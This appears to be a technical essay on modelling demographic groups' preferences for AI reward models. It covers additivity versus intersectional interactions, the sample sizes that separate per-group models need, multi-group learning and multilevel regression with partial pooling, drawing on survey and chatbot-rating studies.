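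In general, if s and t are the departures of two groups, then

|s + t|² = |s|² + |t|² + 2 s·t.

The last term is positive when the departures reinforce each other and negative when they cancel. If the attributes are unrelated, it averages to zero across the cells, leaving the sum of the squares. Starting from 0.0082 for one attribute, the sum would be 0.0164 for two and 0.0246 for three. The real increases are a little smaller.

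These findings cover American adults who answered closed questions in English between 2017 and 2021. The additivity tests used only pairs of attributes, and the contest left out cells with fewer than 100 respondents, such as Black Republicans. None of the respondents compared AI responses, and preferences about a chatbot's tone, length or willingness to discuss a subject may combine differently from opinions about crime or the economy. Rennard and Xypolopoulos stress that additive answer shares don't contradict the broader idea of intersectionality, which concerns people's experiences and the structure of institutions.

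The survey figures also give a rough idea of how much can be inferred about one person from group membership. On the question about bills, the variance of individual answers, measured in the same way, is 1 − 0.34² − 0.40² − 0.26² = 0.66. If groups with three shared attributes have an average squared distance of 0.0204, membership accounts for about 3% of that variance. The real share may well be lower, because this calculation applies an average over many questions to a single one, and that average counts small groups as heavily as large ones.

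### Safety ratings appear to show interactions

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict the survey results. It analysed the wider DICES data, in which 252 people in the United States and India rated the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. The study used a multilevel model, a regression that also gives each rater and each conversation its own baseline. The additive version had terms for race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. The intersectional version also allowed the effect of race to vary with each of the others.

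One study concluded that race affects safety ratings only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the content. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to mark a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Age had an effect by itself, with younger raters marking more conversations as unsafe.

Yet the interactions hardly improved the predictions. With the baselines for raters and conversations, both versions explained 60.4% of the variation in ratings. Without them, the additive version explained 28.1% and the intersectional version 29.7%. Homan and colleagues acknowledge the similar predictive power but argue that the intersectional version is still useful for understanding how the factors combine.

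The conclusion that race matters only in combination with other attributes comes partly from how the regression is set up. In the additive version, race has clear effects. Relative to white raters, the reported odds ratio for a less safe rating is 3.08 for South Asian raters, 2.27 for Indigenous raters and 0.53 for East Asian raters, and none of the 95% intervals includes 1, which would mean no difference. In the intersectional version, the coefficient for "South Asian" falls to 1.27, with an interval that does include 1. But this coefficient now describes only South Asian raters in the reference categories, namely men with a college degree in the first phase of data collection. A weak effect among these men doesn't show that race has no effect on average.

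Evidence for the individual interactions is also limited. The estimate for East Asian women comes from a pool with only 24 East Asian raters of any gender. The interaction for South Asian women has an interval of 0.87 to 2.83, so there may be no interaction. The study reports that less educated Indigenous raters were 3.12 times as likely as comparable white raters to find content unsafe, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71 and the data include only ten Indigenous raters. With more than 40 interaction terms in the model, a few could look substantial by chance.

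One of the largest interactions concerns South Asian raters in the third phase. That phase used different conversations and only American raters, whereas the earlier phases also recruited in India. The model has no term for country, so the difference could reflect the conversations, where the raters lived, or both.

The similar predictive power doesn't rule out interactions either. The model's baseline for each rater can capture that a particular East Asian woman rarely marks anything as unsafe, even without a term for East Asian women. That term would matter when predicting a new rater, who has no baseline. But the study's main test of prediction holds out single ratings rather than whole raters, so it mostly covers raters who already have a baseline.

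Both sets of results could be right. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured typical interactions over a very large number of cells and questions, and a few interactions can be large in particular cells or on particular subjects even when the typical one is small. The two studies also measure different things. Much of what Homan and colleagues estimate is a group's general strictness, which cancels out in a comparison of two responses.

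To settle this, researchers would need to collect comparisons of AI responses from several hundred people per cell, then test whether interaction terms improve predictions for people not in the training data. If they did not, the interactions in the DICES data were probably noise. If they helped for only a few cells or topics, preferences would be mostly additive with some real exceptions.

### What a group label adds for an individual

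If 75% of older women prefer a response, a model that assumes every older woman prefers it will be wrong about a quarter of them. The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. Any system that uses demographic labels to personalise its answers risks making this error.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group labels improve predictions when a model already has data on each person. They used 111,780 judgements of whether online comments were toxic, made by 5,002 Americans who had each judged at least 20 comments. The basic model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each person. A second model added, between these, a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third had the same layers as the second, but with people assigned to groups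 at random.

The group layers made no significant difference for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women, macro F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally) was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with randomly assigned groups. For most groups, random assignment produced the highest average score.

This result provides little evidence about intersections, because the study used one attribute at a time, and the researchers suggest that such groups may be too broad. It also doesn't show that groups judge toxicity alike, because the model had an average of 22 judgements from each person and may already have learned from them whatever the group label would have added.

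Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) deal with both limitations in the follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, to predict 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The ratings covered the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment of texts, and the safety of the DICES-350 conversations. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received all four of the rater's demographic attributes (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both.

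When the test contained new texts but familiar raters, the demographic profile improved the predictions. The rater's identification number improved them much more, and adding the profile to the number made no substantial difference. When the raters were new, the profile's benefit almost disappeared, so the improvement with familiar raters may not mean that the model had learned how groups differ.

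To find out why, the researchers separated raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data from those with common combinations. Profiles helped mostly with the unique raters and brought no consistent improvement for the others. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her profile identifies her as well as an ID number would, and the model can memorise her habits.

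Subgroups with only one person in the data are a serious problem for tests of intersectional models. They become more common as the number of attributes grows, and a model can appear to have learned a subgroup's preferences when it has only memorised those of its one member. Testing on people who were not in the training data avoids this error.

The evidence is mixed. As the 2025 study notes, Eve Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while identification numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. The results evidently depend on the dataset and model. All these studies predict ratings of single texts, not choices between two AI responses.

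### Individual tastes and noise in judgements of chatbots

Shares calculated from the safety study's published estimates give a rough split of the variation in ratings within one dataset. In the model with no demographic terms, differences between conversations account for about 32% and differences between raters for about 28%. The remaining 40% combines noise with individual raters' reactions to particular conversations. Adding demographic terms did not narrow the spread between raters, and adding interactions narrowed it only slightly. This comparison is imperfect because 44 raters did not report their race, so the models probably used different numbers of ratings.

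Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went further and built chatbots for individual people. Two years after the original PRISM study, they invited its raters back, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked with four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- an unmodified Llama model;
- the same model after fine-tuning on the pooled preferences of PRISM raters;
- a model fine-tuned on those preferences with a learned vector for each person;
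- a model whose prompt described the user, either by demographics alone or with a summary of their past preferences.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the model trained on everyone's preferences 4.3 points above the unmodified one, and the model tailored to each person 5.8 points above it. Tailoring therefore added only 1.5 points, about a quarter of the improvement. Prompts that described the user lowered ratings by 3.6 points. Much of that drop came from shorter answers, which people liked less, so it is weak evidence that demographic information is useless.

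The small benefit of tailoring, 1.5 points, may understate how much people's preferences differ. One method, with limited data on each person, may miss much of what makes their preferences distinctive. The pooled model can also adapt to people indirectly, through the questions they ask. In the original PRISM data, for instance, older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people, and women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men. A model that learns what people want in answers on each subject will therefore pick up some group differences without group labels.

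Participants' stated preferences were considerably noisy. They both rated and ranked the four conversations, but ranked their highest-rated chatbot first only 68.8% of the time. Kendall's τ between the two orderings was 0.57, which means that about 78% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. If both measures are equally noisy and their errors are independent, even a model that perfectly predicted each person's underlying order would match only about 88% of the pairs. These chatbots were mostly variants of the same model, so that percentage would probably be higher for responses that differed more.

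The original PRISM data also show that a change of several places in a model's ranking in one region is not clear evidence of a regional preference, because noise and context can easily cause similar changes. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by popularity, one model gained seven places among participants in Africa, and another lost seven in Asia. But rankings also changed with the type of conversation, and they varied so much between random samples of 100 people that any of the top ten models could look like a favourite.

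### Why group averages can still matter

A model can improve at predicting groups without improving at predicting individuals, and vice versa. In the additive example, a model given only age predicts A for older people and B for younger people, and is right 65% of the time. Adding sex changes the predicted share preferring A from 65% to 75% for older women and to 55% for older men. But most people in both groups still prefer A, and most younger women and younger men still prefer B. The model therefore predicts the same choice for each person as before, so its accuracy stays at 65% even though its predicted shares for all four groups are now exactly right. The improvement lowers the training loss only slightly, from 0.647 to 0.625.

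Those ten points matter to a developer who must choose one response for a whole group, because they represent 100,000 people in a group of a million older women. Averages over many prompts can also hide large differences on a few. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of all raters, 59% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two groups had only 23 and 25 people, and the researchers picked the conversation as an illustration. Even so, a safety policy based on the white raters' majority view would have allowed a conversation that most of the Black raters found unsafe.

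The same is true of whole models in PRISM's simulated panels, where choices by white raters left other people worse off. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when shown with other models, so choosing it for everyone would have given most people a model they liked less than another.

A group average can also serve as a starting point for a new user until the system has seen enough of that person's own choices, as Orlikowski and colleagues accept in their 2023 study. The negligible gains for new raters in their 2025 follow-up suggest that this starting point is often weak. But both studies scored predictions of individual ratings. The follow-up also compared the predicted and actual spread of ratings for each text, though not separately by group. Neither study tested how accurately a model predicts the share of a group that holds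 a given view, which is what a group-conditioned preference model has to get right.

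## How many people and comparisons separate group models need

The most direct way to predict each group's preferences is to train a separate reward model for every cell, using only that cell's comparisons. This keeps one group's data from distorting another group's model and doesn't require assuming that preferences are additive, but every model has to learn from scratch.

### The cost of one model, and of many

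Consider one cell and a simple reward model, which describes each response by d fixed numbers, called features, and scores it with a weighted sum of them. The features can come from a language model without its last layer, which leaves only the d weights to learn. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that after N comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

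E ≤ c √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N)].

E is the root-mean-square error in the model's score differences, taken over the pairs in its training data, and c is a constant. γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest score the model allows. If the model allows large scores, γ is small and the bound is weaker, because it is hard to estimate the gap between two scores from a near-unanimous choice. For a given γ, the error shrinks roughly like √(d/N), so a model with twice as many weights needs twice as many comparisons to reach the same error, and halving the error takes four times as many.

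Zhu and colleagues don't specify c, but the standard large-sample approximation gives E ≈ 2√(d/N) if raters divide about evenly on most pairs. With 50 weights and 5,000 comparisons, the error is 0.2, which changes a predicted probability near an even split by about 5 percentage points. That is 100 comparisons per weight, which matches the 100 people needed to estimate a single preference rate with a standard error of 5 points. Fifty weights is a small number, since a language model can supply thousands of features, although penalising large weights during training reduces how many of them matter.

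Training C separate models to this accuracy takes C times as many comparisons as training one. Community Alignment's attributes make 48 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. If each combination has the same number of comparisons, 48 models need 240,000, slightly more than the whole dataset contains for all five countries. Training a separate set of 48 models for each country would take 1.2 million.

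Random recruitment requires more comparisons, because it must continue until the rarest cell has enough. A cell with a share q of the population supplies about that share of the comparisons, so researchers must collect about 5,000/q in total for the cell to reach 5,000. If the rarest of the 48 cells contains 0.5% of the population, they need about a million comparisons. A cell with 10% of the population would then have about 100,000, twenty times what it needs.

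An additive model of the same cells would need one set of 50 weights as a baseline, five more sets for age, one for gender and three for ethnicity. That makes 500 weights instead of 2,400, so 50,000 evenly spread comparisons would give the same accuracy if age, gender and ethnicity did not interact.

A reward model that is accurate on average can still lead to poor responses from a chatbot trained on it. Training pushes the chatbot toward the highest-scoring responses, and a response that raters rarely saw may score high by chance. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the reward model is trained on. Their remedy is to lower each response's score, with larger reductions for more uncertain scores. If the data cover the best responses well enough, the loss then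 shrinks like √(d/N), which they prove is the best possible rate up to a constant. Small cells are more prone to this problem because their few comparisons leave more kinds of response almost unseen.

### Why people and comparisons count separately

The figure of 5,000 comparisons applies only if they are all independent, as they would be if 5,000 people each made one. In practice, each rater makes many, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

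Suppose researchers want to know how often members of a cell choose the shorter of two responses. They ask n raters to make m comparisons each. Every answer has variance σ², and any two answers from the same person have correlation ρ. The sum of one person's answers then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Adding this up over n people and dividing by (nm)² gives the variance of the overall average:

σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (nm).

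An average of N independent answers has variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

n_eff = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If 30 raters make 20 comparisons each and ρ is assumed to be 0.2, their 600 answers are equivalent to 600/4.8, or 125, independent answers. Asking each rater for 100 comparisons would raise this only to 144, and no number of comparisons per rater could raise it above n/ρ, which is 150. Recruiting 60 people to make 10 comparisons each would keep the total at 600 but raise the equivalent to 214.

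About 28% of the variation in the safety ratings that Homan and colleagues analysed lies between raters. If ρ is 0.28, the 2,450 ratings from the seven raters in an average DICES-350 cell would provide only about as much information as 25 independent ratings. The correlation is probably lower in comparisons, where a rater's general strictness cancels out.

A reward model has to learn many tendencies at once, and someone's choices about length say little about their taste in jokes. Their comparisons therefore overlap less than in the single-question case. For a model with d weights, again with raters divided about evenly, the squared error is approximately

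E² ≈ 4d/(nm) + (s²/n)(1 − 1/m),

where s is the standard deviation of individual members' score differences around the cell's average. The first term is noise in individual choices and shrinks with the total number of comparisons. The second comes from having only n people, and beyond the first few comparisons each, only more people can reduce it.

The table shows what a 50-weight model needs for an error of 0.2 if s is 1. At that value of s, two answers by the same person to the same pair would have a correlation of about 0.17.

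| People from the cell | Comparisons each | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | No number is enough | – |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 67 | 6,700 |
| 500 | 11 | 5,500 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |

A hundred people making 67 comparisons each are almost as good as 5,000 people making one each. But 30 people would have to make about 1,000 each to reach the target, and 25 or fewer could not reach it however many comparisons they made.

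Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a more general result, which doesn't depend on weights and features. (They also propose a low-rank reward model.) Their bound limits the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss on the whole population. With the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

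(1/3n) [g + √(g² + 18gn(W/m + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the variance of the loss across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. B is the variance across raters of their average loss. More comparisons per rater shrink W/m but leave B unchanged, so with a fixed number of raters the bound levels off above zero. Adding raters makes the bound fall towards zero like 1/√n, even if each rater makes only one comparison.

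For example, suppose W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 5%. With 30 raters, the bound is 0.159 if each makes one comparison, 0.109 if each makes 20, and 0.105 with an unlimited number each. With 600 raters making one comparison each, it is 0.027.

The variance of the training loss is exactly (W/m + B)/n, which levels off just as the upper bound does. This matters because an upper bound can level off even when the error doesn't. This variance is the effective-sample-size formula again, with ρ = B/(W + B). The bound above applies to a model chosen in advance. For a model chosen by training, g also includes the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced, so more flexible models need more raters.

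Barreto and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget of comparisons is best spent on one comparison per rater, though they accept that this may not be feasible. But if finding each member of a cell costs as much as ten comparisons, the cheapest way to reach the target in the table is to have about 136 people make 45 comparisons each. With only one comparison per person, researchers also couldn't tell individual tastes apart from noise.

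### A direct test of separate and pooled learning

*Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) compares separate and pooled learning in a recommender system. Users arrive one at a time, and each can belong to several groups. The system shows each user K items from a catalogue and sees only that user's ratings of those items. Its regret is the total rating points it loses compared with the best recommendations it could have made.

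A group-blind system, which ignores the current user's groups, can keep losing rating points at a constant rate. Suppose two-thirds of users value only item 1, the rest value only item 2, and the system can show one item. Its best policy is to always show item 1, which loses a third of the possible rating points however long it runs. Ling and Ziani prove that the loss grows linearly whenever the best recommendations for the whole population are not the best for some group.

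One remedy is a separate learner for each intersection. Each uses the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, which takes an item's average rating so far and adds a bonus that is larger for items with fewer ratings. It then shows the items with the highest totals, so it keeps trying items that it knows little about. For a group with a share α of all users, spread over H intersections, the regret after T users is at most

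V [4√(2JKHαT ln(2T)) + 2JKH],

where J is the number of items and V is the highest possible rating. The group's members visit about αT times, so the guaranteed average loss per visit shrinks roughly like √(H/αT). A group with ten times as many intersections needs about ten times as many visits for the same guarantee, much as C reward models need C times as many comparisons. H can also grow exponentially, since eight overlapping groups allow up to 128 intersections within each group.

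Ling and Ziani also prove that, for any algorithm, there are preferences for which the group's regret is at least V√(αT)/(16e), or about V√(αT)/43. Any method can therefore be slow to learn about rare groups. But H does not appear in this lower bound, and the researchers acknowledge that separate learners may not be as slow as the guarantee allows.

The constants are too loose for planning. For a group that makes up 1% of a million users, with a single intersection and a catalogue of 15 items shown one at a time, the guarantee allows an average loss per visit of up to 84% of the highest rating, while the lower bound is about 0.02%.

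The alternative is to pool data by group. Ling and Ziani test two heuristics that keep one table of ratings for each group and one for everybody:

- Inner-Outer UCB finds the best set of items according to each of the user's groups, then shows the set with the highest average total.
- Group-Item UCB scores each item by its highest total among the user's groups, so it can combine items favoured by different groups.

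Neither has a guarantee, because the ratings in a group's table can come mostly from one kind of member. In their counterexample, 80% of users belong only to group A and value item x at 1. Another 10% belong to both A and B and value x at 0 and item y at 0.5. The last 10% belong only to B and value x at 0 and y at 0.6. Group A's average for x stays close to 1 because most of its ratings come from the 80%. The system therefore keeps showing x to people who belong to both groups, who get nothing from it, and group B's loss grows linearly.

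The researchers ran two simulations. The first used real membership patterns from eight Goodreads book clubs but invented the ratings. Each club had its own tastes, and a person in several clubs had the average of those clubs' tastes. The second used ratings from BoardGameGeek, a website for board-game players, with groups based on nine game themes. Each intersection's average rating for a game came from real users in that intersection, with no rule connecting it to the broader groups. The table shows the average final regret at the intersection level.

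| Simulation | Items shown | Group-blind | Separate learners | Inner-Outer | Group-Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads, 15 books | 1 | 728 | 514 | 44 | 44 |
| Goodreads, 15 books | 5 | 2,250 | 615 | 1,097 | 13 |
| Goodreads, 72 books | 5 | 3,940 | 2,742 | 621 | 133 |
| BoardGameGeek, 15 games | 1 | 89,014 | 36,948 | 61,128 | 61,128 |
| BoardGameGeek, 15 games | 5 | 212,756 | 33,921 | 79,981 | 74,248 |
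| BoardGameGeek, 72 games | 1 | 306,411 | 236,752 | 317,283 | 317,283 |

On Goodreads, pooling mostly beat separate learners, and Group-Item UCB did so by a wide margin. The exception was Inner-Outer UCB when recommending five items from the small catalogue, perhaps because it has to take all five from one group's list. On BoardGameGeek, separate learners did better in every comparison. With 72 games and one recommendation, pooling was even slightly worse than ignoring groups.

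Ling and Ziani plausibly attribute the contrast to preference structure, but the simulations also differ in other ways that favour separate learners on BoardGameGeek. Its simulation ran for 10 million visits, compared with 200,000 for Goodreads, so each separate learner had far more time to gather data. The researchers also removed games that nearly everyone liked, to reward personalisation, and accepted an intersection's average for a game even if it came from a single rating. Some differences between intersections are therefore probably sampling noise that the simulation treats as real taste.

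The simulations show what happens under each kind of structure, but not which kind people's preferences have. The Pew surveys are some evidence for a regular structure, although the groups' departures add together in the surveys and are averaged in the Goodreads simulation.

Some of this carries over to reward models. A group-blind reward model has the same permanent loss when groups disagree, and a group's share of the data limits how well any method can learn its preferences. Pooling also has the same trade-off between noise and bias.

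The formulas do not carry over to reward models. A recommender chooses what to show and loses rating points while it explores, but a reward model usually learns from a fixed dataset. The recommender also learns about each item separately, whereas a reward model must score responses that nobody has rated, so the number of features matters more than the number of items. Ling and Ziani also treat every visit as an independent draw from the population, which leaves out the correlation between one rater's answers.

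Their two pooling heuristics also depend on ratings in a way that would not carry over to comparisons. Both follow the group with the highest totals, so a group that rates everything generously could gain too much influence. With comparisons, that generosity would cancel out because it applies to both options.

### One predictor for every group

Multi-group learning seems to offer a way around the cost of many groups. Its goal is a single predictor that does nearly as well on each group as the best predictor for that group, even when the groups overlap. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give an algorithm whose extra loss on every group g is, with high probability, at most a constant times

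√[log(|H| × |G|) / N_g].

Here |H| is the number of candidate predictors, |G| is the number of groups and N_g is the number of training examples from group g. The number of groups appears only inside the logarithm. With a million candidates and 405 groups, keeping the extra loss to 0.1 takes about 1,980 examples from each group, ignoring the constant. With 21,600 groups, the number of cells formed by crossing all seven Pew attributes, it takes about 2,380, which is 20% more per group for 53 times as many groups.

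However, N_g includes only examples from the group itself, so the bound is useless for a cell with one respondent and undefined for an unseen cell. Researchers who recruit at random would still have to keep recruiting until the rarest group had the 2,380 examples it needs.

Multi-group learning also doesn't need fewer examples per group than separate training. If only one group mattered, training on that group alone would need about 1,380 examples by the same calculation. The method is useful when groups overlap. An older woman's comparison counts towards women, older people and older women, and models trained separately on these three groups might make different predictions for her. The algorithm gives one prediction rule that comes close to the best candidate for each of the three groups. For cells that don't overlap, separate models already come close to the best candidate for each cell.

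The algorithm's predictor is complicated and partly random. Tosh and Hsu also give a simpler one, an ordered list of rules of the form "if the person belongs to this group, use this model". Its guarantee is weaker because its extra loss shrinks only with the cube root of the amount of data. The guarantee also depends on the smallest group's share, so one very rare group weakens it for all the others.

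Larger savings are possible when groups agree. Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, compare two ways of learning for k subgroups with a model of complexity d. Collaborative learning needs data in proportion to d + k, apart from logarithmic factors, while the other method needs data in proportion to d × k. With d at 50 and k at 48, that is 98 compared with 2,400. But the saving requires one rule that is accurate for every subgroup, which a group-blind rule cannot be when subgroups make opposite choices. Balashankar and Lees also point out that German Credit, a standard machine-learning dataset of 1,000 people, contains no single women, so it has no data for training or testing a model on that intersection.

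### When separate models hurt

With unlimited data, separate models can never be worse than a group-blind one, because each could copy it. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) prove this for classifiers in *To Split or Not to Split* and show that splitting helps most when groups have similar inputs but different correct answers. This happens in preference data when groups compare the same responses and choose differently. The gain can be much smaller when the groups' inputs differ. If groups ask about different subjects, for instance, a flexible shared model can learn each group's preferences from the prompts.

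With limited data, splitting can make predictions worse. Wang and colleagues' bounds on the gain from splitting include an uncertainty of roughly √(D/n_min), where D measures the model's complexity and n_min is the size of the smaller group's sample. If that sample is small, the gain may be negative. They didn't test this in their experiments on 40 datasets, where they deliberately kept at least 8,000 examples in every group.

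The approximation for a linear reward model gives a rough threshold for when a cell is better served by a separate model. Suppose a shared model has plenty of data, but its predictions of the cell's score differences are off by b on average (again as a root mean square). A separate model does better once its own error, 2√(d/N), falls below b, which happens when N is greater than 4d/b². With 50 weights, if the cell's preferences differ from the shared model's predictions by about 10 percentage points, or 0.4 in score, the threshold is 1,250 independent comparisons. If they differ by 5 points, it is 5,000.

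The number of comparisons a separate model needs therefore depends heavily on what the shared model already includes. An additive model misses only the interactions. If these are about 3 points, which would be consistent with the Pew surveys, a separate model needs about 14,000 comparisons from the cell before it becomes the better choice. Fewer than 200 are enough if the interactions are 30 points, as in the crossed example. Developers rarely know in advance how large the interactions are in each cell.

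## Partial pooling, in which small groups borrow from larger ones

An additive model misses every interaction, and a separate model for each cell may need thousands of comparisons before it does better. Partial pooling estimates each cell as a compromise between the cell's own data and the additive prediction, and relies less on the additive prediction as the cell gets more data. Survey statisticians have long used it to estimate opinion in small groups. They call it "borrowing strength", because the estimate for a cell with few respondents draws on data from larger groups that share its attributes.

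### Weighing a cell's own data against the additive prediction

A multilevel model writes a cell's preference rate as a sum of effects. For women over 65 it is

θ = μ + α(women) + α(over 65) + γ(women over 65),

where μ is the overall mean, each α is the effect of one attribute value, and γ is the cell's interaction effect. If every γ could take any value, the model would simply reproduce each cell's raw rate. The multilevel model therefore assumes that the interaction effects of different cells scatter around zero with a standard deviation of τ. This pulls each estimate towards the additive prediction unless the cell has enough data to justify a departure. The model can treat attribute effects the same way, with a separate standard deviation for each attribute.

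The size of the pull follows from the errors in the two sources. Let a be the additive prediction and ȳ the raw rate among n people from the cell. The additive prediction is wrong by the interaction, which has variance τ². The raw rate is wrong by its sampling error, which has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one person's choice. If the estimate gives weight w to the raw rate and 1 − w to the additive prediction, its expected squared error is

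w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², so the best weight is

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Suppose 70% of a cell's respondents prefer response A, the additive prediction is 50%, τ is 5 percentage points and σ² is 0.21 (which is 0.7 × 0.3). With 20 respondents, the weight w is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0105), or 0.19, and the estimate is about 54%. With 400 respondents, w is 0.83 and the estimate is about 67%. Because σ²/τ² is 84, w equals n/(n + 84), so the additive prediction counts for as much as 84 respondents from the cell.

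| Respondents in the cell | Weight on their data | Estimate | Typical error with pooling | Typical error of the raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 5.0 points | – |
| 20 | 19% | 54% | 4.5 points | 10.2 points |
| 84 | 50% | 60% | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 83% | 67% | 2.1 points | 2.3 points |

The errors in the table assume that the additive prediction has no sampling error and that τ is 5 points. With 20 respondents, pooling cuts the typical error by more than half, but nearly all of that gain comes from the additive prediction, which would typically be off by 5 points if used alone. With 400 respondents, pooling makes little difference.

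Researchers can estimate τ from all the cells together. Suppose many cells have 84 respondents each, and their raw rates scatter around their additive predictions with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 5.0 points, so τ is √(7.1² − 5.0²), or about 5 points. This works even if no single cell has enough people to estimate its own interaction reliably. The model reduces to the additive one if τ is near zero and to separate estimates for each cell if τ is very large.

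The n in the formula must be the effective sample size. In the earlier example, 600 answers from 30 raters were equivalent to 125 independent ones. Counting all 600 would give the answers a weight of 88% instead of 60%, and the model would follow those 30 raters' individual preferences too closely. Multilevel models can avoid this by including an effect for each rater.

These models usually add the effects on the log-odds scale, the scale of reward scores, which keeps predicted percentages between 0 and 100. The weight then has no exact formula, but it depends on n, σ² and τ in much the same way.

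### Population shares and related categories

Multilevel models usually form part of a larger method, multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. Wu and Stephenson (2023), in *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data*, trace it to work by Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little in 1997. Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, describe it and its variants as the state of the art for estimating subgroup opinion. The regression estimates each cell's rate. Poststratification then combines the cells into an estimate for a broader group, weighting each by its size in the population:

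θ̂ = Σ Nⱼθ̂ⱼ / Σ Nⱼ,

where θ̂ⱼ is the estimate for cell j and Nⱼ is the number of people in it. For example, suppose the model estimates that 54% of older women and 40% of older men prefer response A. The sample contains 20 older women and 60 older men, but women make up 55% of older people. Weighting by the sample gives 43.5% for all older people, while weighting by the population gives about 48%.

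Poststratification leaves the cell estimates unchanged, so a system that already predicts for older women doesn't need it. It is useful when a developer has to choose one response for all older people, or for everyone. It requires knowing the size of every cell, and it can't correct for raters who differ from other people in their cell.

Structured priors improve the regression by using known relationships between categories. An ordinary multilevel model treats age bands as unordered labels, so its estimate for people over 65 draws no more on those aged 55 to 64 than on teenagers. A structured prior can assume that neighbouring bands have similar effects. Suppose one age band has no respondents, and the bands on either side have effects of +6 and +10 points. The ordinary model sets the missing effect to zero, the average across all ages, while the structured one sets it to about +8. Neighbouring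 regions can share data in the same way.

*Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) found that structured priors gave better estimates than ordinary priors, even when some groups rarely responded. The paper leaves open how to choose between structures. Age has an obvious order, but religion and ethnicity don't, and a wrong assumption about which groups resemble each other would pull estimates in the wrong direction.

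### Cells with no data

When n is zero, w is also zero, so the model estimates the interaction as zero and uses the additive prediction alone. For women over 65, that prediction is μ + α(women) + α(over 65).

The best guess for an unseen cell's deviation from the additive prediction is zero, but the true deviation is uncertain. With τ at 5 points, the 95% range for the cell runs about 10 points either side of the additive prediction, and more if the attribute effects are also uncertain. More data on other cells cannot narrow this range below the width τ implies.

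With more than two attributes, the model can also include interactions between pairs. If the data contain no Hispanic Catholic women over 65, the model can still estimate how Hispanic women, Catholic women and older Catholics differ from their additive predictions, leaving only the three-way and four-way interactions at zero. Pairs of values have many more respondents than full combinations, so pairwise interactions are often the most detailed structure that the data can support.

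### A test on Korean media use

Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared partial pooling with its alternatives on data from the Korea Media Panel Survey, which asks people which media they use. The 2024 wave included 8,675 people in the age range studied, and Kim divided them into 14 cells using two sexes and seven age bands. Kim drew 200 random samples at each of five sizes (about 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people), used ten methods to estimate the share of each cell that used a given service, and scored the estimates against the full survey. In one version of the test, Kim withheld each cell in turn and used the methods to predict it from the other 13.

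Kim registered the methods and the rule for declaring a winner before running the comparison. However, Kim was already familiar with the data, and a pilot with 100 respondents had informed the predictions.

The table shows the average error in percentage points for six services, including YouTube, messaging and paid subscriptions. With 100 respondents, cells in the sample have about seven people each.

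| Method | Sampled cells, 100 people | Sampled cells, 800 people | Withheld cells, 100 people | Withheld cells, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate from each cell's respondents | 10.9 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| Overall average for every cell | 12.2 | 11.3 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| Pooling towards the overall average | 7.5 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| Multilevel model | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Synthetic respondents as a fixed prior | 7.8 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
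| Synthetic respondents with a bias correction | 8.0 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 7.9 |

With 100 respondents, the multilevel model was about as accurate as direct estimation with 400, which had an error of 6.5 points. The advantage was similar at the other sample sizes. Direct estimation was still less accurate at 800 respondents, although Kim had predicted that it would catch up between 200 and 400.

Pooling towards the overall average helps when a cell has some respondents, but for a withheld cell it predicts only that average. The multilevel model combines the effects of two attributes, sex and age, so its predictions for withheld cells kept improving as data on the other cells grew. This was a fairly easy test, because the other sex in the same age band always stayed in the sample.

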